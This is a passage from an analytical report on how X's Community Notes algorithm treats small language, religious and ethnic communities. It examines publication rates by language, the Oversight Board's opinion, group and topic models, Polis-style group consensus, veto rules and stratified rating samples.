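Most of the available evidence on small communities concerns languages, because X's public files do not label raters by group but do contain the text of every note, which outsiders can sort by language. Sorting notes this way gives no direct information about their raters, and it misses any minority that writes in a majority language.

### Publication rates by language

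Andreou and Sirivianos identified notes in ten languages by the characters they contain and looked most closely at Greek. Of the 2.33 million notes in their June 2026 data, 1,921 (0.08%) contain Greek script. X had published 149 of these, or 7.76%, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The Greek notes also drew fewer ratings, with a median of 19 compared with 37 for all notes. 51% of the Greek notes had fewer than 20 ratings, compared with 33% overall.

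A shortage of ratings can keep a note from appearing even if everyone who rates it likes it. To allow for this, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated what the publication rate of Greek notes would be if they had the same spread of rating counts as notes in general. They divided the notes into six bands, from 5–9 ratings up to 500 or more, found the Greek publication rate in each band, and averaged the six rates, weighting each by the share of all notes in that band.

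To illustrate the adjustment with two bands and invented numbers, suppose 75% of all notes have few ratings and 25% have many, but in a small language the split is 90% to 10%. In that language, X publishes 6% of the notes with few ratings and 30% of those with many. Its actual publication rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.4%. If its notes had the same split as all notes, the rate would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 30 = 12%.

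| Detected language | Notes | Median ratings | Published | Published, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Portuguese | 411,056 | 33 | 13.26% | 13.74% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Turkish | 134,332 | 35 | 13.21% | 13.34% |
| German | 62,338 | 30 | 12.13% | 13.20% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
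| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

After the adjustment, the Greek rate is 11.68%, and its margin of error (9.96% to 13.50%) includes the global rate. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that Greek notes lack ratings but that the publication rule does not treat them worse than other notes, so Greek speakers look more like an absent group than an outvoted one.

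However, the pattern behind this average varies with the number of ratings. X publishes a smaller share of Greek notes than of other notes in every band below 100 ratings, and a larger share above that. Among notes with 100 to 499 ratings, it published 30.71% of the Greek ones and 17.71% of all notes. This band has only 254 Greek notes, but they include about 78 of the 149 Greek notes that X published.

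The main weakness of the adjustment is that publication attracts ratings, so some Greek notes may have reached 100 ratings because X had already published them. In an extreme case, notes in a small language would reach 100 ratings only if X published them. The publication rate among that language's notes with at least 100 ratings would then be 100%. Since about 24% of all notes have that many ratings, the language's adjusted rate would be at least 24%, even if X had published only 1% of its notes.

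The real data are less extreme, but the adjustment probably makes the languages with the fewest ratings look better than they are. Korean has the lowest median and rises the most. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore report both rates side by side.

The global rate is also a fairly low standard. Eight of the ten languages exceed it before any adjustment, so English notes, which have no detector of their own, presumably fall below it. The adjusted Greek rate is still lower than the German one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

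Hindi is the exception, because its notes get nearly as many ratings as the average note but X publishes a smaller share of them. The adjusted rate is 9.29%, and its entire margin of error, from 8.17% to 10.41%, is below the global rate. Hindi notes may deal more often with divisive subjects, or they may be less well written. Their raters may also disagree along lines that the main axis does not capture, which would be an example of the problem this report examines. Andreou and Sirivianos say they cannot separate the effect of a community's size from that of its mix of topics or raters.

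X can use separate models for some communities, but it rarely applied them to the Greek notes. X's records assign no modelling group to 1,885 of the 1,921 notes, and none of the 149 published notes got its status from a group model.

### Communities with hardly any notes

A publication rate describes only the notes that people write, and Andreou and Sirivianos also dropped notes with fewer than five ratings. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, looked at participation across a wider range of languages. They ran language-identification software on all 671,358 notes written between September 2024, by which time the program was available worldwide, and June 2025, and found 79 languages. They conclude that the program has had strong uptake in some language communities but failed to catch on in others.

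They also propose a test of X's models for newer regions and non-English communities. These models are meant to compensate for having fewer contributors, so if they succeed, X should publish a similar share of notes in every language, whatever its size. The unadjusted rates in the table range from 7.76% to 14.70%, so the compensation seems incomplete. But the rates don't fall steadily as the language communities get smaller, since X publishes Korean notes about as often as Japanese ones.

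Volunteers who write notes in a small language may also lack sources to cite. Stewart and colleagues confirm that raters find notes more helpful when the notes cite professional fact-checkers, although few do. If a language's only fact-checking organization closed, volunteers would lose that source.

The participation gap is very wide in South Asia. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025), only 1,737 of 1.85 million public notes are in South Asian languages. That is 0.094% of the notes, while the region has about 4.9% of X's monthly users. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many South Asians use X in English and the count leaves out their English notes.

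The Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025) gives separate figures for ten Indian languages up to early December 2025. The Alliance, an Indian group, submitted them to the Oversight Board to argue against replacing professional fact-checkers with community notes.

| Language | Notes | Writers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1,264 | 389 | 40 |
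| Urdu | 544 | 204 | 9 |
| Tamil | 224 | 100 | 4 |
| Malayalam | 83 | 26 | 0 |
| Marathi | 70 | 45 | 0 |
| Bengali | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| All ten languages | 2,241 | 805 | 55 |

(The total of 805 is the sum of the ten counts, so it includes anyone who wrote in two languages twice.)

Some of these zeros are stronger evidence of an obstacle than others. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 8.3% of all proposed notes were published. At that rate, there is a 42% chance that none of ten Bengali notes would be published, so the Bengali zero is almost no evidence of one. For 70 Marathi notes, the chance is only about 0.2% if we treat the notes as independent, so Marathi notes probably do face some obstacle.

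Of the 2,241 notes, 1,928 still needed more ratings and only 17 had the status Not Helpful, so outright rejection is rarely the obstacle. X gives the same status to notes that lack raters and notes that lack agreement, so some of the 1,928 may have had plenty of ratings, all from one side.

The Alliance's figures also give some reason to doubt the Hindi result above. A rate of 8.39% on 2,540 notes means about 213 published notes, but six months earlier the Alliance found only 40 in Hindi and none in Marathi. Growth may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Andreou and Sirivianos counted a note as Hindi if it contained any character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali. This would include English notes that quote a Hindi slogan, so the low rate may partly describe notes written in English.

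The Center's account of why South Asian notes fail is less reliable than its note counts. The Center says that fewer than 40% of drafts in South Asian languages pass X's tests, compared with about 65% in English. The Trusted Information Alliance, citing the Center's research, gives rates of 2.30% for South Asian languages and 8.25% globally, which are much closer to other published figures. The Center also says that 40% of raters must find a note helpful, apparently confusing this share with the 0.40 threshold for a note's intercept.

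### What the single factor tracks in 13 countries

Language counts can't show which disagreements the model bridges, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study in *Science Advances* gives some indication. It found that X's factor aligns with left and right across 13 countries. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, it also found that Community Notes leaves too much polarizing content without notes around elections.

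The factor's close match with left–right position is reassuring in a country where that is the main division, but it may be a bad sign where politics also divides people by religion or ethnicity. The more closely a single factor matches one division, the lower its maximum correlation with any division unrelated to the first. If ethnicity is unrelated to left–right position, for example, a factor that has a correlation of 0.8 with left–right position can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with ethnicity. If the correlation with left–right position is 0.95, the maximum falls to 0.31.

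These correlations are invented, and the ceiling does not apply where religious or ethnic groups line up with the political camps. Measures of ideology also cannot show whether the factor separates religious or ethnic groups within a camp. That would require comparing the factor with raters' religion or ethnicity.

The finding about elections may matter especially for small languages. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, people write only a handful of notes a week in each South Asian language until an election approaches, when the number jumps 10- to 20-fold for two or three weeks. If Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result also holds in South Asia, contributors in these languages are most active when X is least likely to publish notes on divisive posts.

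### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, started its own community notes in the United States in 2025, initially using X's open-source algorithm. Later that year it asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when expanding the program. In its request, Meta suggested that there might be fewer notes in countries where disagreement is "driven more by socio-ethnic divides than political ideology". It also asked the Board not to examine how the algorithm works.

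In an opinion published on 26 March 2026, the Board warned that community notes could favor dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups. It was as concerned about harmful notes appearing as about useful ones failing to appear. Raters who otherwise disagree may approve a note because they share a prejudice, and the Board considers this more likely when members of a minority have poor internet access and so contribute less. It adds that in a violent conflict, such a note could incite attacks on the minority.

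The Oversight Board had little data to test this argument. Meta gave it some overall figures in confidence, such as the numbers of contributors and published notes in the United States, but not the ratings. The Board therefore relied mostly on research about X, together with 23 public comments, two roundtables and advice from experts. In one of the comments, DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) point out that a lack of notes in minority languages would matter far more in some countries than in others, but that outsiders cannot assess this unless Meta is more transparent.

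The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* probably takes its evidence from India from a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, the only source linked on the page of the PDF that discusses that evidence. The Center's summary consists of note counts and examples of abusive notes. In its two main examples, one note insulted political opponents and the other abused public institutions, and X published neither. These cases show that people try to misuse the system, but not that hostile notes get published because raters share a prejudice.

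The Board's warning is thus based mainly on how the algorithm is designed. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it doesn't establish how often such notes appear.

The Board says Meta should not introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, or in those with persistent obstacles to internet access. Meta should wait where it cannot support a country's languages or attract enough contributors who use them. But for countries whose violent divisions do not fit on one axis, the Board advises only "extreme caution". Meta could begin in places similar to those it already has data on and test the system elsewhere before launching it. The Board also reports experts' view that nothing technical prevents the algorithm from using several axes.

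When these considerations conflict, the Board gives more weight to harm that notes cause than to harm they fail to prevent. For a religious minority, the risk of a hostile published note therefore counts for more than the risk of a missing correction. This ranking makes sense for deciding whether to launch community notes in a country, because not launching them prevents hostile notes. It is less useful where notes already exist, since making publication harder would also block corrections that a minority needs.

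The Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it applies the criteria. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), last updated on 5 June, that it is implementing the recommendation "in part". It promises to consider the criteria and to update the Board as the expansion develops. Meta does not discuss minority groups or the number of axes in its response, and it does not commit to changing the algorithm.

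### Evidence about religious and ethnic minorities

The most direct example involving a minority may be a case in the Trusted Information Alliance's submission. The Alliance says a polarizing post targeted a demographic group, but doesn't name the group. A contributor proposed a note citing a fact-check, but X did not publish the note. The Alliance blames the requirement for agreement across ideological lines. Without the ratings, we can't tell whether the two sides disagreed, too few people rated the note, or raters found it unhelpful for some other reason.

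The riots in Britain in summer 2024 provide evidence on a larger scale. After the killing of three children in Southport, false claims on social media helped drive riots in which people targeted mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports a finding by the think tank Demos that Community Notes failed to mitigate the false information behind the crisis, partly because users could see so few of the notes. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that spread false information at the time. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note.

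These findings show that Community Notes did little to correct false claims when a religious minority was in danger, but they don't establish that the model ignored Muslim raters. Notes on fast-moving and politically divisive subjects like this one often arrive late or fail to win agreement, whether or not a minority is involved.

Studying the model itself would require data on ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed ratings but grouped notes only by language and topic. Stewart and colleagues and the two South Asian reports mainly counted notes and their writers. None of these studies measured how members of a religious or ethnic minority rate notes, where the model places those members, or whether X publishes notes they support less often than other notes.

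The public data make such a study difficult because the categories the Oversight Board lists, such as user enrollment and the geographies of notes, don't include religion or ethnicity. Meta plans to publish the same categories, so its data would have the same limitation.

Researchers could more easily compare publication rates by subject, using the keyword search suggested earlier to find notes about a minority. But as Stewart and colleagues point out, X's files do not include the posts themselves, so the search would miss any note that does not name the group.

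The result would also be hard to interpret. If X published few notes about a minority group, it might be withholding corrections that the group's members wanted or blocking notes that they found demeaning.

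## Separate models and group-by-group agreement

When one axis cannot represent a small community, X can fit a separate model to that community's ratings, as it already does for some of its modelling groups. Some platforms for public deliberation instead rank a statement highly only if every group tends to agree with it. A group without its own axis can then keep a statement from ranking highly, as long as the platform knows who belongs to the group.

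### How X's group models work

X's published code includes 14 numbered group models, the last of which is for trials, and another model that apparently handles notes needing more ratings. Each uses the same one-axis equation as the main model, but the program fits it only to ratings by members of one modelling group.

After fitting the model, the program keeps a note's score only if at least 80% of the note's ratings came from the group and the note's author belongs to it. Members' ratings of other notes still help place the members on the group's axis.

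The earlier four-note example shows how a separate fit can help. The main model placed the notes at +1, +1, −1 and −1, so someone who rated them +, −, +, − ended up at 0. Suppose a language community divides over religion, and half its raters rate the notes +, −, +, − while the other half do the reverse. In a joint fit, outsiders' ratings keep the notes at their original positions, and everyone in the community ends up at 0. A fit to the community's ratings alone moves the notes to +1, −1, +1 and −1 and puts the two halves at opposite ends of the axis.

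When the community rates a note of its own, the separate model stops the larger side from publishing it alone. Suppose 15 religious members find a note helpful, five secular members do not, and the baseline is 0.3 as before. If all 20 raters are at 0, the note's intercept is 0.45 and the basic rule publishes it. If the two groups are at +1 and −1, the intercept is 0.20 and the note stays unpublished. These figures use the summed penalty, as in the first examples.

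Fitting a separate model to a group can also raise a note's intercept. If ten members all sit at +1 on the main model's political axis, their unanimous approval gives a note an intercept of only 0.12. If the group's own axis puts five of them on each side, the same ratings give the note an intercept of 0.69.

A separate model would help a completely isolated community much less. If members and outsiders have rated no notes in common, the joint model doesn't tie the members' positions to anyone else's, so a single axis can already follow the main division within each set of raters. Separate models help most when a community rates many of the same notes as other people but divides over them differently.

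### Whom the group models miss

A separate model for each country could represent a large religious minority, but not one that supplies only 4% of its country's ratings. Each country's model still has only one axis, and by the earlier estimate, a group that differs on every note would need to make up about 22% of all raters to displace politics from that axis. The same share applies within a country if politics divides its raters as strongly as it divides X's raters overall. In a country with 50,000 raters, the minority would need about 11,000 of them, instead of 235,000 worldwide.

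X could in principle create a modelling group for the minority itself, but the 80% condition would exclude many of the notes that matter most to its members. If 20 members rate a note, the group's model can score it only while no more than five outsiders have rated it. Notes on widely seen posts will soon exceed that limit, and those notes are the most likely to affect what outsiders believe about the group.

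The authorship condition excludes more notes. The group's model can only score notes that members wrote and few non-members have rated, so it cannot score an outsider's demeaning note about the minority, even if every rating comes from members.

A community also needs a modelling group, and X's records show none for nearly all of the Greek notes discussed earlier.

### Pooled groups, topics and the final decision

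X also runs variants of the model on different slices of the ratings. According to Community Notes, each variant uses the same modelling logic and parameters.

| Model | Ratings in the fit | Notes it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Core | from areas where the program is well established | those with most ratings from these areas |
| Group | from one modelling group | at least 80% of ratings from the group, and an author in it |
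| Multi-group | from several modelling groups together | the same conditions, applied to the pooled groups |
| Topic | on notes about one topic | those about the topic |

The multi-group scorer reuses the group scorer's code almost unchanged. Pooling communities in one model could help those too small to support separate models, but they then have to share one axis. If two language communities are divided over different questions, that axis will tend to reflect the division in whichever community supplies more ratings on the notes they share.

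Topic models come closer to what a religious minority would need, because they do not restrict who rates. X labels posts that contain certain words, then trains a classifier on these labels to find related posts that lack those words. For each topic, it fits one model to all the ratings of notes on that topic. The code marks a note as confidently scored only if it has at least five ratings from each side of the topic's axis.

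A topic model for notes about the minority would drop all the notes on which the minority's members rate like everyone else. If politics still divided raters as strongly on the remaining notes, members would again have to supply about 22% of the ratings for the model's axis to reflect their disagreement with other raters rather than politics. But if politics explained only a fifth as much of the disagreement on those notes, between 4% and 5% would be enough, provided there were enough ratings to distinguish the pattern from noise. This makes a topic model promising for subjects on which left and right mostly agree. X would still have to choose the minority as a topic and pick the words that identify it.

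Several models can score the same note, so X must reconcile their results. *Scoring Output Analysis*, an outside contributor's proposed addition to X's code repository, examines the results for 2.56 million notes in data from February 2026. The main model for established areas decided the status of 77% of them. Its results matched those of the model for newer areas 93.5% of the time, while group models matched these two models only about 57% of the time.

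The analysis also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sets of verdicts achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the group models, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.16, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 49% of notes. The group models therefore add either a lot of information or a lot of noise, and agreement rates cannot distinguish the two. The 57% agreement rate may also understate how often the models agree about whether to publish a note, because the analysis appears to treat "needs more ratings" and an internal status called "firm reject" as different verdicts, although neither publishes a note.

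A firm reject prevents models that run later from overriding the decision, so a group model's approval cannot save a note that an earlier model has firmly rejected. The group scorer does not set the intercept threshold that triggers a firm reject, so a group may be unable to block a note in this way.

### Requiring each group to agree

Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, compares the approval of different groups directly. Participants submit short statements about an issue and vote on one another's, and the platform sorts the voters into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula that scores each statement:

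score = product over all groups of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

Each fraction estimates how likely a random member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate moderate when a group has cast few votes, and set it to 1/2 when it has cast none.

Suppose 80 of the 100 voters in each of two large groups agree with a statement. Each group's fraction is 81/102, or about 0.79, and the product of the two fractions is about 0.63. The table adds a small third group.

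| Votes from the small group | Its fraction | Statement's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Three, all agreeing | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Three, all disagreeing | 0.2 | 0.13 |

Three people can change the score by a factor of four. If they reject this statement and approve another that only 60 of 100 voters in each large group support, the second statement ranks higher, with a score of 0.29. If a Community Notes model placed the same three people near the middle of its axis, their objections, among 203 ratings, would barely change the intercept.

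But if a group never votes, every statement's score is multiplied by the same 1/2, so the ranking doesn't change. The product can therefore help an outnumbered group only if its members vote.

The formula also depends on Polis finding the group. Polis fills each gap in the table of votes with the statement's average, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, and runs a clustering algorithm on the map (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). If a member of a small group has voted on only five of 100 statements, Polis fills in the other 95 with averages of other people's votes. That person will probably land near the middle of the map, much as X's penalty keeps occasional raters near zero. A small group has a better chance of showing up in two dimensions than on X's single axis, but its voting pattern still has to be strong enough to shape one of them.

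### A test with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A platform can avoid this difficulty by asking participants which group they belong to. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that did this with civil society peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations, and used Remesh, a discussion platform that employs the lead author.

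They defined three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Using only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either.

How the organizers group people can greatly change the result. Suppose 40 Israeli Jews and 40 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza all support a statement, but ten Palestinian citizens of Israel all oppose it. The lowest approval rate in any group is 80% (40 out of 50) if the organizers count those ten as Israelis, but zero if they count them as a separate group.

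Each group first held its own dialogue, and then about 120 people took part in a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on some of each other's, and an algorithm estimated their missing votes. The team shortlisted a statement if its estimated agreement exceeded a threshold in every demographic group, or if the Community Notes model, which they also fitted, gave it a high intercept and a factor near zero.

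Konya and colleagues added the second route because requiring agreement from many demographic groups could exclude a statement that bridged the most important division. A single wrong estimate for one subgroup would be enough to exclude it. This is the main objection to group vetoes, and it arose here with only around a hundred participants.

A language model condensed the shortlist into clearer statements, which local language experts and representatives of the sides reviewed. All participants could then vote on all the final statements, and no votes were estimated. The team ranked the statements by measures that did not depend on the number of participants from each side. One measure was the lowest agreement in any group. For another, the team scored participants' preferences within each of the three groups and averaged the scores, so a group of ten counted as much as a group of 50.

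Five demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region won at least 84%. The top-ranked demand, for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, won at least 92% in each group. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest figure, 84%.

These results show that some items can pass even when each group must agree, and even during a war. They are much weaker evidence about the public or about X, because the participants had chosen peacebuilding as their work. The ranking rule was not compared with another method, so we cannot tell how much it contributed. The organizers also selected which results to publish.

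Konya and colleagues warn that methods based on agreement may favor vague statements, because people agree more easily on abstractions than on specifics. This would be a more serious defect for Community Notes, because a note has to specify what is wrong with a post, whereas a general call to condemn violence can still be useful.

### Every group is a possible veto

If each group independently accepts a note with probability 0.8, two groups will both accept 64% of notes, five will all accept 33%, and ten will all accept 11%. Requiring every group's consent could therefore leave very few notes to publish.

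This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that groups accept notes independently, while a clear and well-sourced note is likely to please many groups at once. Suppose instead that each group accepts 70% of the notes with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.45. Each group still accepts 80% of notes overall, but all five groups accept 55% of notes instead of 33%.

Small groups also cause vetoes by accident. If each member of a group has an 80% chance of approving a note, and the rule requires 70% approval, the note passes about 94% of the time with 30 raters from the group. With three raters, all of them have to approve, which happens only 51% of the time. The groups that most need protection would therefore unintentionally block the most notes.

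Whether a group should be able to veto a note deliberately is a harder question. Blair and colleagues cite an argument from social choice theory that large, homogeneous groups of dissatisfied people should be able to block proposals. This argument is weaker for a group that makes up 1% of the raters. It also concerns proposals that people will have to live under, whereas a note makes a factual claim, and a group's discomfort with an accurate note is not by itself a reason to hide it.

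One reply is to soften the rule so that a group's opposition counts heavily without being decisive. Blair and colleagues analyze a family of averages, called *p*-means, that does this. If two groups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the population and approve a statement at rates a₁ and a₂, the score is

(w₁ × a₁^p + w₂ × a₂^p)^(1/p)

Setting *p* to 1 gives ordinary total approval. As *p* falls, the less satisfied group's approval rate counts for more, until it is the only one that counts. The next table applies this to the earlier case, in which the majority group (96% of raters) approves a note at a rate of 0.9 and the minority group (4%) approves it at 0.1.

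| *p* | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (total approval) | 0.87 |
| 0 (weighted geometric mean) | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 0.44 |
| −∞ (lowest approval rate) | 0.10 |

At a *p* of −1, the minority's opposition clearly lowers the score, but a note with very strong support from other raters could still pass. The method does not determine which *p* is right, so someone has to decide how much total approval should outweigh a small group's objection.

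Another reply is to require consent only from the groups that a note affects. With two political camps and five minorities, a rule requiring consent from all seven groups would pass 21% of notes under the independence assumption. If a note about one minority needed consent only from that minority and the two camps, 51% of such notes would pass. Notes about none of the minorities would need consent only from the two camps, so 64% of them would still pass.

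This reduces accidental vetoes but requires deciding whom each note affects. A word list like the one X uses for topics would miss a note that insults a community without naming it. The rule would also let a religious community veto accurate notes about its own leaders' false medical claims. X could limit this by letting the group's objection trigger a stricter threshold or a review of the sources instead of blocking the note outright.

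None of these vetoes helps a group that needs a correction published. If the correction doesn't appear because other raters are indifferent to it, as in the earlier example, also requiring the group members' consent would not get it published.

### Agreement on every axis or on any axis

A model with several axes faces a similar choice between requiring agreement across every axis and accepting it across any one of them.

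Only the stricter version would let a minority with its own axis of disagreement block a note that both political camps approve. But the permissive version could let through a correction that the political camps disagree about, if both the minority and other raters find it helpful.

The permissive version, which accepts agreement across any axis, has a serious weakness because it can publish a note that only one party supports, as Birdwatch's old majority rule could. Suppose 80 raters on the left approve a note, 20 on the right reject it, and half of each camp trusts institutions. Approval is then 80% both among raters who trust institutions and among those who do not, so the note bridges the trust axis perfectly and the rule would publish it.

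Blair and colleagues propose an average in place of either extreme. Each statement divides participants into those who approve it and those who do not. Their method measures how well another statement bridges each of these divisions and averages the results, without sorting people into fixed groups. They report that, in tests on data from a Polis conversation and French elections, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own.

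This method doesn't have to find the minority as a cluster, but averaging across divisions dilutes the minority's influence. Suppose 1% of statements separate the minority from everyone else, and the method scores each division by the lower of the two sides' approval rates. If the minority unanimously rejects a statement, its score on those divisions might fall from 0.9 to 0, but its overall score would fall by only 0.009.

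X's data are also too sparse to apply the method directly, because it requires people who have voted on both of the statements it compares. If the ratings in the June 2026 data were spread evenly, two notes chosen at random would share an average of 0.008 raters. Comparing only notes about related subjects would help, since the same people are more likely to rate both.

A possible compromise from the peacebuilder study is to be permissive when shortlisting statements and strict in the final vote. In Community Notes, agreement across any axis would qualify a note for further rating, but publication would still require support across the axes relevant to its subject. No one appears to have tested such a rule on X's ratings.

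### Who defines the groups

Every rule that gives a named group a say needs a list of groups and a way to assign people to them. Choosing the groups is partly a political decision. A single category for Muslims would combine Sunnis and Shias, who may disagree about a note on one of their festivals. Separate categories would add another possible veto. In the peacebuilder project, representatives of the sides reviewed the questions and the results together. X would have to make comparable decisions for many countries at once.

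The simplest way to label raters is to ask which groups they belong to, but a few hostile users could falsely claim to belong to a small group and control its vote. Checking these claims would require evidence of religion or ethnicity, which is more intrusive than asking for the label.

X may not need to ask raters whether they belong to a minority. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* points out that a platform could define groups by how people respond to a few hand-picked comments. X could select notes about a minority and group together raters who respond to them in a distinctive way. The group would then have to judge different notes. Otherwise, X would define the group as the people who reject a note and then conclude that the group rejects it. The groups would also be based on shared opinion, so they could include sympathetic outsiders, and the method may still reveal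 many members' religion.

The privacy risk is particularly high on X because it publishes its ratings. The files use pseudonyms, but two random notes rarely share a rater, so someone who knows two notes that a person has rated could often find that person's row. The row would show how the person rated every other note they rated, and also their religion if the files included it.

X could keep the labels private and publish only each group's result, but then outsiders could no longer reproduce its decisions from the public data. Group results can also reveal how individuals voted. Under the Polis formula, if a group casts three votes and its fraction is 0.8, all three members agreed.

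Konya and colleagues kept participants anonymous because people whose opinions became known could be at risk and could have to choose between honesty and safety. They also limited the demographic questions to preserve anonymity. Four religions, two genders, four age bands and five regions already make 160 combinations, more than the number of people in their joint dialogue. They published no figures for individual groups.

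X could reduce the risk of exposure by withholding any group result based on fewer than, say, 50 raters. But this would exclude the smallest communities from the protection, even though a few ratings from known members can be enough to detect their objection to a note.

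## Collecting more ratings from small groups and reweighting those that exist

A platform can oversample a small group by collecting more ratings from its members, or reweight the group by making their existing ratings count for more when it fits the model. Only oversampling adds information about what the members think, because reweighting uses the same ratings with different weights.

### Ratings from randomly chosen people

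Most ratings come from people who chose which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active contributors are selective about what they rate and substantially more polarized than contributors overall.

X also collects population-sampled ratings, which come from users who answered a randomized notification. Once a note has at least eight of these ratings, X fits a separate intercept to them. It can withhold a note that would otherwise be published if this intercept is at most 0.3 and more than 0.15 below the usual one. The sampled raters must include people from each side of the main axis, presumably so that one political camp cannot trigger the check alone.

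Suppose a note's usual intercept is 0.45 and its intercept from the sampled raters is 0.25. X can withhold the note because 0.25 is below 0.3 and the gap between the two intercepts is 0.20. If the intercepts are instead 0.42 and 0.28, the note can appear because the gap is only 0.14.

X introduced the check as a defense against coordinated rating. Campaign organizers can send hundreds of people to a note, but they can't choose who gets the notifications. The check also corrects for uncoordinated self-selection, such as when a note mostly attracts people who already dislike the post's author. The correction is incomplete because people still decide whether to answer, and those offended by the note may be more likely to do so.

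Random sampling still yields few ratings from small groups. If a religious minority makes up 2% of the people who answer, a random sample of eight raters will include none of its members 85% of the time (0.98⁸ = 0.85). A sample of 250 raters would include five members on average, and it takes about 460 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least five.

Even members who are in the sample will rarely change the result. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, the eight raters are all near the middle of the axis, and we ignore the penalty. If three reject the note and five find it helpful, the sampled intercept is 0.325, which is too high to trigger the check. At least four would have to reject it, and the chance that eight random raters include four or more members of a 2% group is about one in 95,000.

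The check can also only hold notes back. It offers nothing to a group that needs a correction published.

Waiting for more volunteers has a similar limit. According to a March 2025 change to X's documentation, every note that qualifies for publication waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a statistical model predicts that it will lose its Helpful status. If members of a small group supply 2% of the ratings that arrive in that time, 50 extra ratings will include an average of one from the group.

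Researchers can reduce self-selection after ratings are collected. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes on the same post using only people who had rated all of them, so a note could not score higher just because it attracted more lenient raters. This left 663 of 1,597 posts. The remaining raters closely resembled the full set in leniency and political leaning, but that comparison can't show whether they included the same share of a religious minority. If no members of that minority rated the post, filtering the existing raters can't add their ratings.

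### Setting a quota for each group

A stratified sample fixes in advance how many people to take from each group. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) did this for the two American parties. The researchers recruited 1,354 people to evaluate notes and had at least three Democrats and three Republicans judge each one. This quota guaranteed party balance, but the study left out people who belonged to neither side, because it excluded anyone who chose the neutral option when asked for their political affiliation.

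*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) set much larger quotas, and not all of its groups were political. For each of six Reddit communities, the researchers sought 800 ratings from people who matched the community's demographic profile and 800 from people who did not. For a forum where people ask men questions, the two groups were men and people who were not men. The researchers recruited participants through separate, demographically filtered links on the recruitment site Prolific. The study concerned posts about well-being, not fact-checks, but it shows that researchers can fill quotas of this size when they know who belongs to which group and can pay people to take part.

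The next table compares random and stratified samples for a group that makes up 2% of raters.

| Sample | Total ratings | Members expected | Chance of no members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at X's minimum | 8 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Random | 50 | 1 | 36% |
| Random | 250 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Stratified, with a quota of 10 members | 50 | 10 | 0% |

A quota does not by itself give the group more influence. Suppose the 40 other raters in the stratified sample average 0.9 and the ten members average 0.1. The plain average is 0.74, but it treats the group as 20% of raters. To estimate what all raters think, we have to return each group to its real share:

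0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884

The members' objection has almost disappeared again, but X has learned that the group rejects the note, which it could not have learned from one member. This matters only if the publication rule uses the group's result separately, as rules based on group-by-group agreement do.

The quota also creates work for the group's members. In 2024 and 2025, contributors wrote roughly 15,500 notes a week, and X published about 1,300 of them. If a group has 1,000 active raters and X wants ten of them to check each note before it appears, each member has to answer an average of 13 requests a week. If members answer only one request in ten, X would have to send each of them 130 a week. Restricting the quota to notes on subjects that concern the group would reduce this to a reasonable number.

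Targeted requests could also help a group get its own axis, because the number of members it needs falls with the square of how densely they rate the notes on which the group differs. In the earlier example of a group that differs on 1% of notes, the group would need about 266,000 members if each rated two of those notes, about 11,000 if each rated ten, and about 2,700 if each rated 20.

X could lower the number further by asking every member to rate notes from the same short list. If each member's 20 ratings were drawn from the same 2,300 notes instead of 23,000, the formula gives about 270 members and 5,300 ratings. These figures are probably too low, because a pattern concentrated in so few people departs even further from the theorem's assumptions. The calculation still shows why X's random notifications are of little use for this purpose. They go to different people for each note, so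 two members of a small group will almost never receive the same one.

### Giving existing ratings more weight

Reweighting multiplies each rater's squared errors by a weight *w_u* before adding them up:

Σ w_u × (actual rating − predicted rating)² + penalties

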